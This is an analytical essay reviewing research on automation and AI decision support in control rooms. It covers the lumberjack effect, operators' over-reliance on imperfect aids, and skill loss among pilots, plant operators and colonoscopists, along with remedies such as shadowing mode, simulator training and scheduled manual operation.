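In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works and worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A system has a higher DOA if it does more of the work at one stage of a task or also takes over later stages, such as choosing an action after interpreting the data.

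The group had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation raised the measure and −1 if every step lowered it. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
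|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Of these results, the benefit in routine work is the best supported. The evidence on failures is weaker and more mixed than the average suggests. Five of the nine experiments pointed towards worse performance, three showed practically no effect, and one pointed towards better performance. The analysis recorded no effect for Metzger and Parasuraman's study, although that study found that controllers detected the critical conflict better manually. The analysis combined related measures from each study into one ranking, which may have hidden the difference.

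Tau also reflects only the order of the conditions. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do best with the most automated one and equally well with the other two. Of the three pairs, two follow the predicted order and one is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. It has that value whether the best system prevents half of all errors or one in fifty. An engineer can learn from the meta-analysis whether performance tends to rise or fall with more automation, but cannot use it to weigh the gain in routine operation against the loss when the automation fails.

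The figure for situation awareness also needs care because the researchers measured low awareness partly by counting errors of omission and commission, alongside direct tests of what people knew. Any link between low awareness and over-reliance is therefore partly a matter of definition. Results also differ between studies. In the dynamic control task of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation.

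The trade-off appeared sharpest where software went beyond interpreting information and began to choose the action. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that line, but only two measured performance after a failure, with an average tau of −0.90. One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three aids in a supervisory control task. Two experiments are a thin basis for a design rule, though the result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation. If the result holds, a learned policy in recommendation mode is already on the riskier side, because it proposes an action before the operator has worked one out.

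### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore looked for the effect among licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. They carried out realistic procedures with a computerised procedure system, either by hand or at one of three degrees of automation.

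Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. They had taken a similar position in an earlier exchange, based on twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

Wickens and colleagues agree that such studies are badly needed but dispute the conclusion. Their most important objection is that the lumberjack effect is a prediction about failures of the aid itself, such as a procedure system that proposes a wrong step or suddenly stops. In the simulator, a valve in the pressure relief system did not close, but the procedure system kept working correctly.

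This objection seems right. A procedure system that still works can help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so there is little reason to expect more automation to make the crew worse at it. The equivalent on a power grid would be a dispatcher who handles a failed line with the help of a sound assistant. Over-reliance is dangerous when the assistant gives wrong advice, such as recommending coupling the busbars when this would raise the current. The nuclear experiment provides evidence about automation that works, which is the more common case in practice, but not about automation that gives wrong advice.

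### Why the results differ

The type of failure could explain why performance held up, but not why awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues suspect that the improvement reflects how awareness was measured. Crews judged how important plant parameters were in a given situation, which depends partly on general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position is crucial without knowing whether the valve is open. An automated procedure might well direct attention to the right parameters while leaving the crew less sure of their values, so both sides could be right, but about different aspects of awareness.

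The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate decline after failures, because its statistical power was low. Wickens and colleagues report that there were eight crews in each condition and that each crew worked under several conditions. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences between the two conditions. Low power does not explain the rise in awareness, however, because the experiment did detect that.

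The operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems also showed a reliable trend in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues reply that the questions addressed the disputed point more directly than any other measure in the study. Operators can misjudge their own performance, as the pilots with the false engine alert did, but such ratings are a reason to test real failures of the aid before dismissing the risk.

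Expertise alone probably does not explain the disagreement. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were experienced and still missed the conflict more often with the aid. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in teams as well, even though crew members can catch each other's mistakes and a student working alone has no one to do so. Realistic work could help by giving operators alarms, trend displays and written procedures to check a proposal against, whereas a simple laboratory task may offer only the aid and one or two gauges.

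Results also differ within the nuclear industry. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency operating procedures and found good performance and lower mental workload at a high level of automation, but reduced situation awareness. This is close to the pattern in the meta-analysis, although the study did not test what happens when the automation fails. The dispute will be hard to settle without an experiment that compares licensed crews using a procedure system that occasionally proposes a wrong step with crews carrying out the same procedure by hand.

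### Recommendations in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied software that recommends control actions in a chemical plant. In three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, 47 chemical engineering students with some knowledge of process control ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air.

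In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to slow a pump while a backup started up. In the last and hardest scenario, a temperature control failed in the heat recovery section, and adjusting the cooling water didn't solve the problem. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault on site.

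All participants had on-screen procedures for each alarm. About half also had a panel with recommendations from two models. A probabilistic model based on expert knowledge identified the likely fault, sometimes before an alarm, and selected the relevant step of the procedure. If that step required a setting such as a valve opening, a program trained by reinforcement learning calculated the exact value. Participants had to acknowledge a recommendation and then carry it out themselves.

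Participants who received recommendations reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The final consequences, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues present these comparisons as normalised averages and describe significance tests only for links between measures, so it is hard to judge how reliable each difference is.

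The paper contradicts itself on situation awareness. The abstract and conclusion report an increase with the recommendations, but the results and discussion report a decrease. One formula may have added to the confusion. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire, normally gives the score

understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much the person has available. Abbas and colleagues print only "demand − supply", and a low value of that would be a good sign. But their other measure, which covered monitoring, planning and intervention, was also lower with the recommendations. A real decrease is therefore the more likely reading.

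Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with recommendations looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures. This varied from person to person, and some used the procedures to check the advice. Participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the suggestions. If the same is true in real control rooms, the operators who rely most on a system will be those least able to notice when it is wrong.

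The recommendations helped less in the hardest scenario. The reactor needed constant adjustment, so the recommended setting kept changing, and participants couldn't follow it precisely while handling a flood of alarms. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating such a task fully or leaving it to the operator. Full automation would spare the operator from copying numbers from one panel to another, but the operator would then face the takeover problem that Endsley and Kiris describe.

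Abbas and colleagues treated the recommendations as optimal, so they could not count how often participants followed bad ones. They found that participants paid less attention to the procedures and probably had lower awareness, conditions in which over-reliance could develop. The software learned in a simulator and from expert knowledge rather than from operators' past actions.

### When the advice is a copy

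Advice copied from operators could be riskier than other advice because it is wrong in the same situations as they are. For example, suppose a dispatcher choosing between two remedies picks the wrong one in 10% of cases, half because of a mistaken habit and half because of lapses in attention. A model trained on this dispatcher's log reproduces the habit but not the lapses. An independent program is also wrong in 10% of cases, but its errors are unrelated to the dispatcher's.

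| | Copied model | Independent program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 5% | 10% |
| Agrees with the dispatcher's own choice | 95% | 82% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that a choice they agree on is wrong | 5.3% | 1.2% |

The copied model is more accurate than the independent program, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the dispatcher is right. All of its errors coincide with the dispatcher's, so no disagreement prompts a second look. A dispatcher who takes agreement as confirmation would be wrong in about one case in 19 with the copied model and one in 82 with the independent program.

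Training on the whole staff's log would average out individual habits but keep the shared ones, which nobody in the room is likely to question.

The risk could be even greater if people examine familiar advice less closely. The Irish controllers responded faster to their own earlier solutions, but a quick response to safe advice may only mean that the controller recognised it. Familiarity could also make some errors easier to notice. If a faulty sensor led the model to propose something the operator would never do, the proposal would stand out more than it would from a program whose reasoning always looks strange.

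The evidence so far supports separate parts of the argument. Metzger and Parasuraman showed that professionals can miss what an aid misses, and in the Irish experiment, controllers more readily accepted advice in their own style. The claim that people are worse at catching copies of their own errors is an inference. The experiments on imperfect aids did not test it, because their systems were not trained on the participants' decisions.

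### Explanations, uncertainty and deciding first

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it contains something the operator can check. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) presents transparency as helpful when an aid for resolving air traffic conflicts is imperfect. In MAHALO, stating the intended distance between aircraft let controllers see when the advice conflicted with their preferences. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the recommendations as easier to understand also had better situation awareness, but this may be because people who understood the plant well also understood the advice better.

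The most natural explanation for advice from a model that copies operators is that dispatchers chose the same remedy in most similar cases. That is true and may be persuasive, but it doesn't reveal whether those dispatchers were mistaken. "Coupling the busbars will take 80 amperes off the line" is a better explanation because a load-flow calculation can show whether it is wrong.

Displaying uncertainty raises a similar problem. When a behavioural clone assigns a probability of 95% to an action, the 95% is an estimate of how likely operators are to take the action, not how likely it is to work. A clone trained on pilots' decisions, for example, would assign a high probability to landing from an unstable approach, because pilots usually do land. A more useful display would warn operators when the current state is unlike anything in the log. This would alert them to possible mistakes from distribution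 shift, but not to mistakes the clone learned from operators' shared habits.

Abbas and colleagues built a form of uncertainty into their recommendations. The probabilistic model calculated a range of reasonable settings, and the panel showed the exact value from the reinforcement learning program only if it fell within that range. Otherwise, participants saw only the range. This keeps precise but implausible numbers from the operator, who must choose a value when the two models disagree. The experiment compared the whole panel with no panel, so it does not show how much this safeguard contributed.

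When operators decide before seeing advice, as in shadowing mode, they have to assess the situation independently. This addresses the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed, and it should make errors of commission rarer because operators can compare the proposal with their own choice. The system gives no warning when the operator and the model make the same mistake, so the protection is incomplete. In the weather-avoidance test of the Cognitive Shadow, participants often switched to the model's choice, but the models were built to predict those participants' choices, not to find the best route, so we can't tell from the switches whether decisions improved.

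Because shadowing takes time, a control room could reserve it for less urgent decisions and use recommendation mode for urgent ones. Operators would then exercise the least independent judgement on urgent decisions, where mistakes are hardest to reverse, so an automatic simulator check of each proposal would be most valuable there.

Practice with failures is another possible remedy. Ordinary practice does not remove complacency, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency fell sharply in experiments where the automation's reliability varied over time. Instructors can let operators experience wrong proposals in simulator training, without making the working system less reliable. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that experiencing automation failures during training affects how people use an aid. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included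 such training, so their participants met their first failure unprepared.

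## Experiments and field data on loss of skill

Students who learned to start up a simulated plant forgot much of the procedure within two weeks. Experienced airline pilots who flew without their usual automation handled the controls fairly well but made serious mistakes in navigation and diagnosis. It is less clear whether working with AI makes skilled people worse. After doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI for some patients, they found fewer growths in the patients they examined without it, but a Norwegian trial found no lasting decline.

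### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument about automation and skill comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It concerns process plants in which machines handle normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with the rest.
2. People keep a skill only by using it. They recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they build it up by acting and seeing the results.
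3. Automation removes most of the occasions for practice.
4. When operators do have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the task is harder than usual.
5. Automation therefore demands the most skill from people who have had the least practice.

Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the process settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. An operator who has only watched the screen for years may have become inexperienced again, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

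The argument is weaker where automation often needs help. Bainbridge points out that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may need the largest training budgets. Computer advice may not solve the problem, because an operator who follows instructions gets no practice in working out what to do. This concern applies more to recommendation mode than to shadowing mode, in which operators decide first.

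Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that all this applies to AI for as long as people have to correct its mistakes. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because operators learn from experience what a program does well and badly, and that knowledge goes out of date if the program keeps changing. A dispatcher who learns in March to ignore a model's proposals during construction work might be ignoring good advice by June, after the model has been retrained a dozen times. Endsley also lists AI's limited intelligence among the ironies, a judgement about the systems of 2023 that is now dated. But better software strengthens the argument about skill, because it gives operators fewer reasons to step in.

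Software that learns from operators fits Bainbridge's first step especially well, because a learned policy is most reliable in the situations that operators handle every week. If a control room hands over decisions as the model becomes good enough to make them, operators will first stop practicing the most common decisions and will be left with the cases they have practiced least.

### Fading, missed learning and departure

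Deskilling can mean at least three things in a control room. An experienced dispatcher may forget how to find a switching remedy without the software's help. A newcomer who has always had the software may never learn how. And the people who know how may retire or lose their jobs, which lowers the overall skill of the control room even if no individual gets worse.

Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Such a plant would look safe for years. Tests of its experienced staff would show few problems, and the loss of skill would become apparent only after they left.

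To detect fading, researchers need to test the same people before and after the software arrives. To detect missed learning, they need to compare newcomers who trained with the software to those who trained without it. Personnel records list who left but not what they knew.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on which skills survive disuse. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

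Automation does much of the flying for airline pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew with full automation, then by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, and then by hand without it.

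The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact. During arrivals, they missed 8% of assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with full automation and 15% to 23% when flying by hand, but the differences were not statistically significant. The exception was the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets without the guidance display and 2 of 32 with it, according to the paper's table of results (the text reverses the comparison).

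Navigation went worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves from one leg of the route to the next, and asked pilots to use radio beacons:

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
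| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one of the pilots completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still work the equipment, but they made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, then created such faults. The pilots found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to work out what it was. All 16 remarked on a lagging altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the others in the cockpit, and 12 left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed down so far that they set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

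This experiment did not measure loss of skill directly. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, without an earlier score for comparison, so some may never have been good at these tasks. In a survey, all 16 said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation but no longer practised it, which makes forgetting a likely explanation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that people who stop following the automation's work lose the skill, but people who concentrate poorly may just be worse at both following the automation and navigating.

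The division between handling and thinking is discouraging for control rooms. A dispatcher needs almost no physical skill to open a breaker on a screen. The difficult part is working out which lines can carry more current and what will happen in an hour, which is closer to the navigation the pilots found hard. Chemical plant operators who adjust valves by hand depend more on timing, and Bainbridge may have been too pessimistic about that part of their work if they once learned it thoroughly.

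### Two weeks without practice

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured forgetting in a task much like an operator's. Across three experiments, they trained 240 engineering students to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. Students had three minutes to complete the basic procedure's 13 steps, such as opening a valve once a tank held 200 litres. Another version added a choice that depended on temperatures, and the most complex version required students to run a second sequence alongside the first.

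Initial training took two hours. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher session of about half an hour, and a week after that everyone had to start the plant without help. Some refresher groups practised the start-up four times with the manual, some had a single attempt without it, and others did written exercises. These were the average amounts of purified gas, in litres, at the final test:

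| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a choice | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| One test run | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Written exercises | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |

In the fixed-sequence experiment, students without a refresher produced 337 litres at the end of training and three-quarters less two weeks later. Output among students who practised fell from 329 litres to 207. These falls are somewhat misleading because the researchers compared each person's best of four attempts after training with their first attempt two weeks later. Even someone who had forgotten nothing would probably do worse by that measure. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since Frank and Kluge assigned students at random and measured everyone in the same way.

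Practice seems the safest choice, but it was clearly better than the test run only for the task with two sequences at once. For the other two tasks, the difference in output could have been due to chance. The practice group also ran the plant four times and had the manual, so it may have benefited from more repetition as well as from the type of refresher. The written exercises were nearly useless for the sequence with a choice, which should concern any plant that relies on paper tests.

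An operator with ten years' experience would forget more slowly than a student with two hours' training. The result applies best to procedures that even experienced staff seldom perform, such as restarting a plant after a full shutdown. The students also forgot because time passed, without any AI doing the task for them. To show that AI causes loss of skill, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, or observe the same people before and after they start using it.

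### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made a before-and-after comparison of that kind in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After that, the same doctors worked with or without the software depending on the date.

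The researchers looked only at procedures without AI. In the three months before the AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

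But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, and adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall remained. They could not adjust properly for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown in more than a third of cases.

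Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so the rate with AI should have gone up if the patients had stayed the same and doctors had kept their skill. Either the doctors had become less careful both with and without AI, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study's data can't show which explanation is right.

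The fall also varied between centres. By my calculation from the published counts, the rate fell by about 1 and 4 points at two of the centres, and by 8 and 12 points at the two that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Leaving out the centre with the highest starting rate reduces the overall fall from 6 points to 4.5. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the season as another possible explanation, since the study compared autumn with winter.

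Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to the AI's help and looked less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. That would be a problem of attention, and it could disappear quickly.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after the AI has gone. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

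| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian one did not count the smallest growths, which are probably the easiest to overlook.

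Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline may last only as long as people expect help. That would be reassuring if a control room switched its software off for good, but not if the software failed one night, because the operators, like the Polish doctors, would still be used to working with it.

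Neither AI system learned from the doctors who used it, and spotting a growth is a different task from choosing a remedy for an overload. The doctors also kept doing all the physical work and looking at the same picture, so they had more practice than an operator who supervises software in execution mode. But a missed adenoma causes no immediate alarm, while a dispatcher who overlooks an overload usually finds out soon, and that feedback could help maintain skill.

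### Newcomers who learn with AI

After AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors' odds were practically unchanged, at 1.03 times the starting level, once the statistical model allowed for differences between doctors. Their unadjusted rate was still higher after AI (36.3%) than before (31.9%), but most of that difference comes from which doctors did the procedures. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, and two of those three had the lowest starting rates in the group.

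The trial can't show whether AI slowed the trainees' learning, helped it or made no difference. The rate did not change, but the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and people at that stage might have been expected to improve with or without AI. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group of trainees who went through the same months without AI.

Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging but have similar weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their detection without it did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, but gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a harmful effect of AI. *The implementation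 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors' independent work, reports better quality among those who had trained with AI, though one talented trainee could produce that result in such a small group.

How much trainees learn from AI help probably depends on its form. Polyp software points to a spot, and the trainee learns from seeing what a polyp looks like. A switching proposal gives a dispatcher the answer without the search that led to it. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment, people who received that kind of help did not learn from it. To find out whether trainee dispatchers do, a company would have to randomly assign them to train with or without proposals, then test them all without proposals.

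### Measuring operators' own skill

None of these studies measured operators' unaided skill before and after the introduction of a system trained on their own actions. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, by ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, has a similar setting but a different design. It reports a trial of ways to measure skill decay, with five military air traffic controllers in a simulator, as a preliminary step towards refresher training tailored to each person.

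A grid company could run the missing study at moderate cost. Before the software goes live, every dispatcher would handle a set of simulated overloads, including a few rare ones, without help. The company would then give the software to randomly chosen teams a year before the others, and repeat the test every six months with new overloads of equal difficulty. If only the teams with the software got worse, the software would be the likely cause, because a changed grid or a hard winter would affect every team.

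Shadowing mode could also provide a continuous measure of skill, since the computer stores each dispatcher's first choice before showing any message. Engineers could run those choices through the grid simulator to see whether they were getting better or worse over the years. Some tests with the software off would still be necessary, because the mammogram experiment suggests that people may take less care when they know a message will catch their mistakes.

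### Skills that operators no longer need

Some loss of skill does no harm. If no aircraft will ever again need to navigate by radio beacon, pilots can forget how to do it. Bainbridge accepts a similar point about industrial plants. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, a machine can do it, and operators don't need the skill to rescue the process. Where a failure develops within seconds, operators have no time to step in, so the automatic response has to be reliable.

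Nobody can simply switch off a power grid or air traffic while engineers repair the software, so operators have to keep working without it. They need only the skills to do so with the tools that would still work. For example, if a learned policy fails but the grid simulator keeps running, dispatchers must be able to think of possible remedies, but they can use the simulator to calculate flows. A company could list what operators would have to do without each program and train them for that.

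Operators also need skill while the software is working. They have to judge its proposals, and when a new line or wind farm changes the grid, they have to handle the first few overloads without a useful example in the log. If the policy learns from operators, it also depends on their ability to find good remedies.

### Simulator training

Simulators let people practise without risk to the plant. Cuypers, Boelen and Logist (2025), in *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants*, describe their use at the chemical company BASF, where an ageing workforce and more automation are reducing operators' experience. The simulators combine a model of the process with its control system and safety logic. Operators use them to learn how the process works, rehearse procedures and deal with disturbances. Cuypers and colleagues, who are BASF engineers, report lower training costs, less risk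 and better efficiency, but these benefits to the company are not measures of how much skill operators keep.

Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested shorter refreshers in the chemical industry, which, unlike aviation and shipping, has no common standard for them. Their paper, *What should I do now?*, reports that 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. A separate teamwork exercise for 45 people took place on the job. The results fit Frank and Kluge's finding that a short session of realistic practice helps, at least for a while.

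The content of training matters more than access to a simulator. Seven of the 16 pilots in the NASA experiment said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already warned that instructors cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing faults. On this view, it makes little sense to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them for cases no procedure covers.

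Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning fast and accurate reactions required an expensive replica. Dispatchers mostly need to practise diagnosis and planning, so a cheaper simulator may cover much of their training. Instructors could draw exercises from the action log by replaying a real overload that the software handled, hiding the software's answer and asking the dispatcher for a remedy.

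### Keeping the knowledge of retiring operators

A learned policy could preserve some of what experienced staff know, such as which worn breaker to avoid, after they retire. The kiln controllers of the 1970s preserved rules that operators could put into words, but a learned policy can also capture habits that nobody has explained.

But the model preserves dispatchers' actions but not their reasons. A newcomer may see that the software never uses a certain breaker and have no way to find out why. For emergencies that a dispatcher saw perhaps twice in a career, an interview before the dispatcher leaves may be more useful than the entire log.

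The model would be more useful for training dispatchers than for replacing them. Newcomers could decide first and then see what the retired dispatcher would probably have done, along with a simulation of both choices. This would give them the practice and feedback that Bainbridge considers essential. Without the simulation, they would learn only to agree with their predecessor, even when the predecessor was wrong.

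### Scheduled manual operation

Bainbridge's most direct remedy is to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Some operators would welcome this. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since watching a machine is boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

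Leaving practice to individual choice doesn't work well. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the NASA experiment at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two also switched off the guidance display, and none practised navigating by beacon, the skill in which they later made the most serious mistakes. A useful schedule would therefore name the tasks to practise. For a dispatcher, manual operation should mean finding a remedy without seeing the software's proposal, because entering its choice by hand would exercise no useful skill.

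The Polish centres followed a similar schedule, with AI on some days and not on others, and detection without AI still fell. If AI was the cause, working without it on about half of all procedures was not enough to prevent the decline. Practising without AI may also mean that doctors find fewer adenomas. They found adenomas in 22.4% of patients on days without AI and 25.3% on days with it, a difference of about three patients in every hundred, which could be due to chance.

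The more the software outperforms operators, the more a control room loses by running a shift manually. If the software saves money on redispatching, each manual shift gives up some of that saving, and if it prevents overloads, each manual shift adds risk. Managers can limit both by choosing quiet periods and keeping the simulator check in place, but operators then have less to practise. Manual work may also need more people than are on duty, especially at plants that have cut staff since automating, as some waste incinerators have.

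Manual shifts would give operators almost no practice with rare emergencies. If one shift in ten is manual, a disturbance that happens once in ten years on average will fall on a manual shift about once in a century. Manual shifts can keep everyday judgement in use, but operators have to practise emergencies in a simulator. Shadowing mode is a less risky form of everyday practice because the software can still catch some slips, though it takes more of operators' time than accepting a proposal.

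## Experiments on people and systems that learn from each other

A 2020 experiment with the Cognitive Shadow comes closest to demonstrating mutual learning. Participants who made a choice first, and then saw a message if the software disagreed, became more accurate, and so did the models that learned from them. These participants kept their advantage after the researchers removed the software. Participants who saw a proposal before choosing did no better than people without help. Experiments with rescue robots have shown that people can learn a lot about a machine partner without the pair performing any better.

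### What would count as mutual learning

To show that dispatchers and a model learn from each other, researchers have to find that the model gets better because of the dispatchers, and that the dispatchers get better at working without the model. They also need a control group that does the same work without a model, because people usually improve with practice and models usually improve with more data. Suppose everyone handles 100 simulated overloads at the start and 100 new ones three months later:

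| Correct remedies out of 100 | At the start | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers who work with a model, tested without it | 60 | 72 |
| Dispatchers who work alone | 60 | 70 |
| Model that learns from the first group | 50 | 65 |
| Model that learns from the second group | 50 | 58 |

The dispatchers with a model improved by 12 points, but 10 of those came from practice alone, so they gained only 2 from the model. Their model improved by 15 points, of which 8 came from having more decisions to learn from and 7 from the dispatchers.

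A simulator or some other independent standard has to decide which remedies are correct, since agreement can rise without either side improving.

Some tasks require both the person and the software, so researchers cannot test either one alone. They could instead swap partners, pairing an experienced person with an untrained copy of the software, and the trained software with a newcomer. If both pairs do better than a newcomer with untrained software, each side has learned something it can use with other partners. If only the original pair does well, the two have just adjusted to each other.

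In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) use "co-adaptation" for changes that arise within seconds to hours and may soon disappear, and "co-learning" for changes that develop over hours to weeks, persist, and possibly carry over to other situations. By these definitions, a single-session experiment can show little more than co-adaptation.

### Shadowing and recommendation modes compared

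Lafond and colleagues ran their comparison in a simulation where participants judged how threatening aircraft were. Some had no help, some used the Cognitive Shadow in recommendation mode, and others used it in shadowing mode.

Shadowing made both people and models more accurate, while recommendation had no advantage over working without help. The researchers then removed the tool without warning, and the benefits of shadowing remained. Neither mode changed workload. Participants at first trusted the software less in shadowing mode, perhaps because they saw its output only when its answer differed from theirs, but this difference in trust soon faded.

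The experiment meets the main requirements for mutual learning. The models did better when they learned from people in shadowing mode, those people did better without the software, and the control group makes practice an unlikely explanation. Removing the software without warning is a particular strength, because participants could not prepare by paying closer attention.

The model's improvement is harder to interpret than the participants'. For a model of this kind, accuracy can mean how often it rates aircraft correctly or how often it predicts the person's rating. People who become more consistent are easier to predict, so a model can get better at predicting their ratings without learning anything new about threats.

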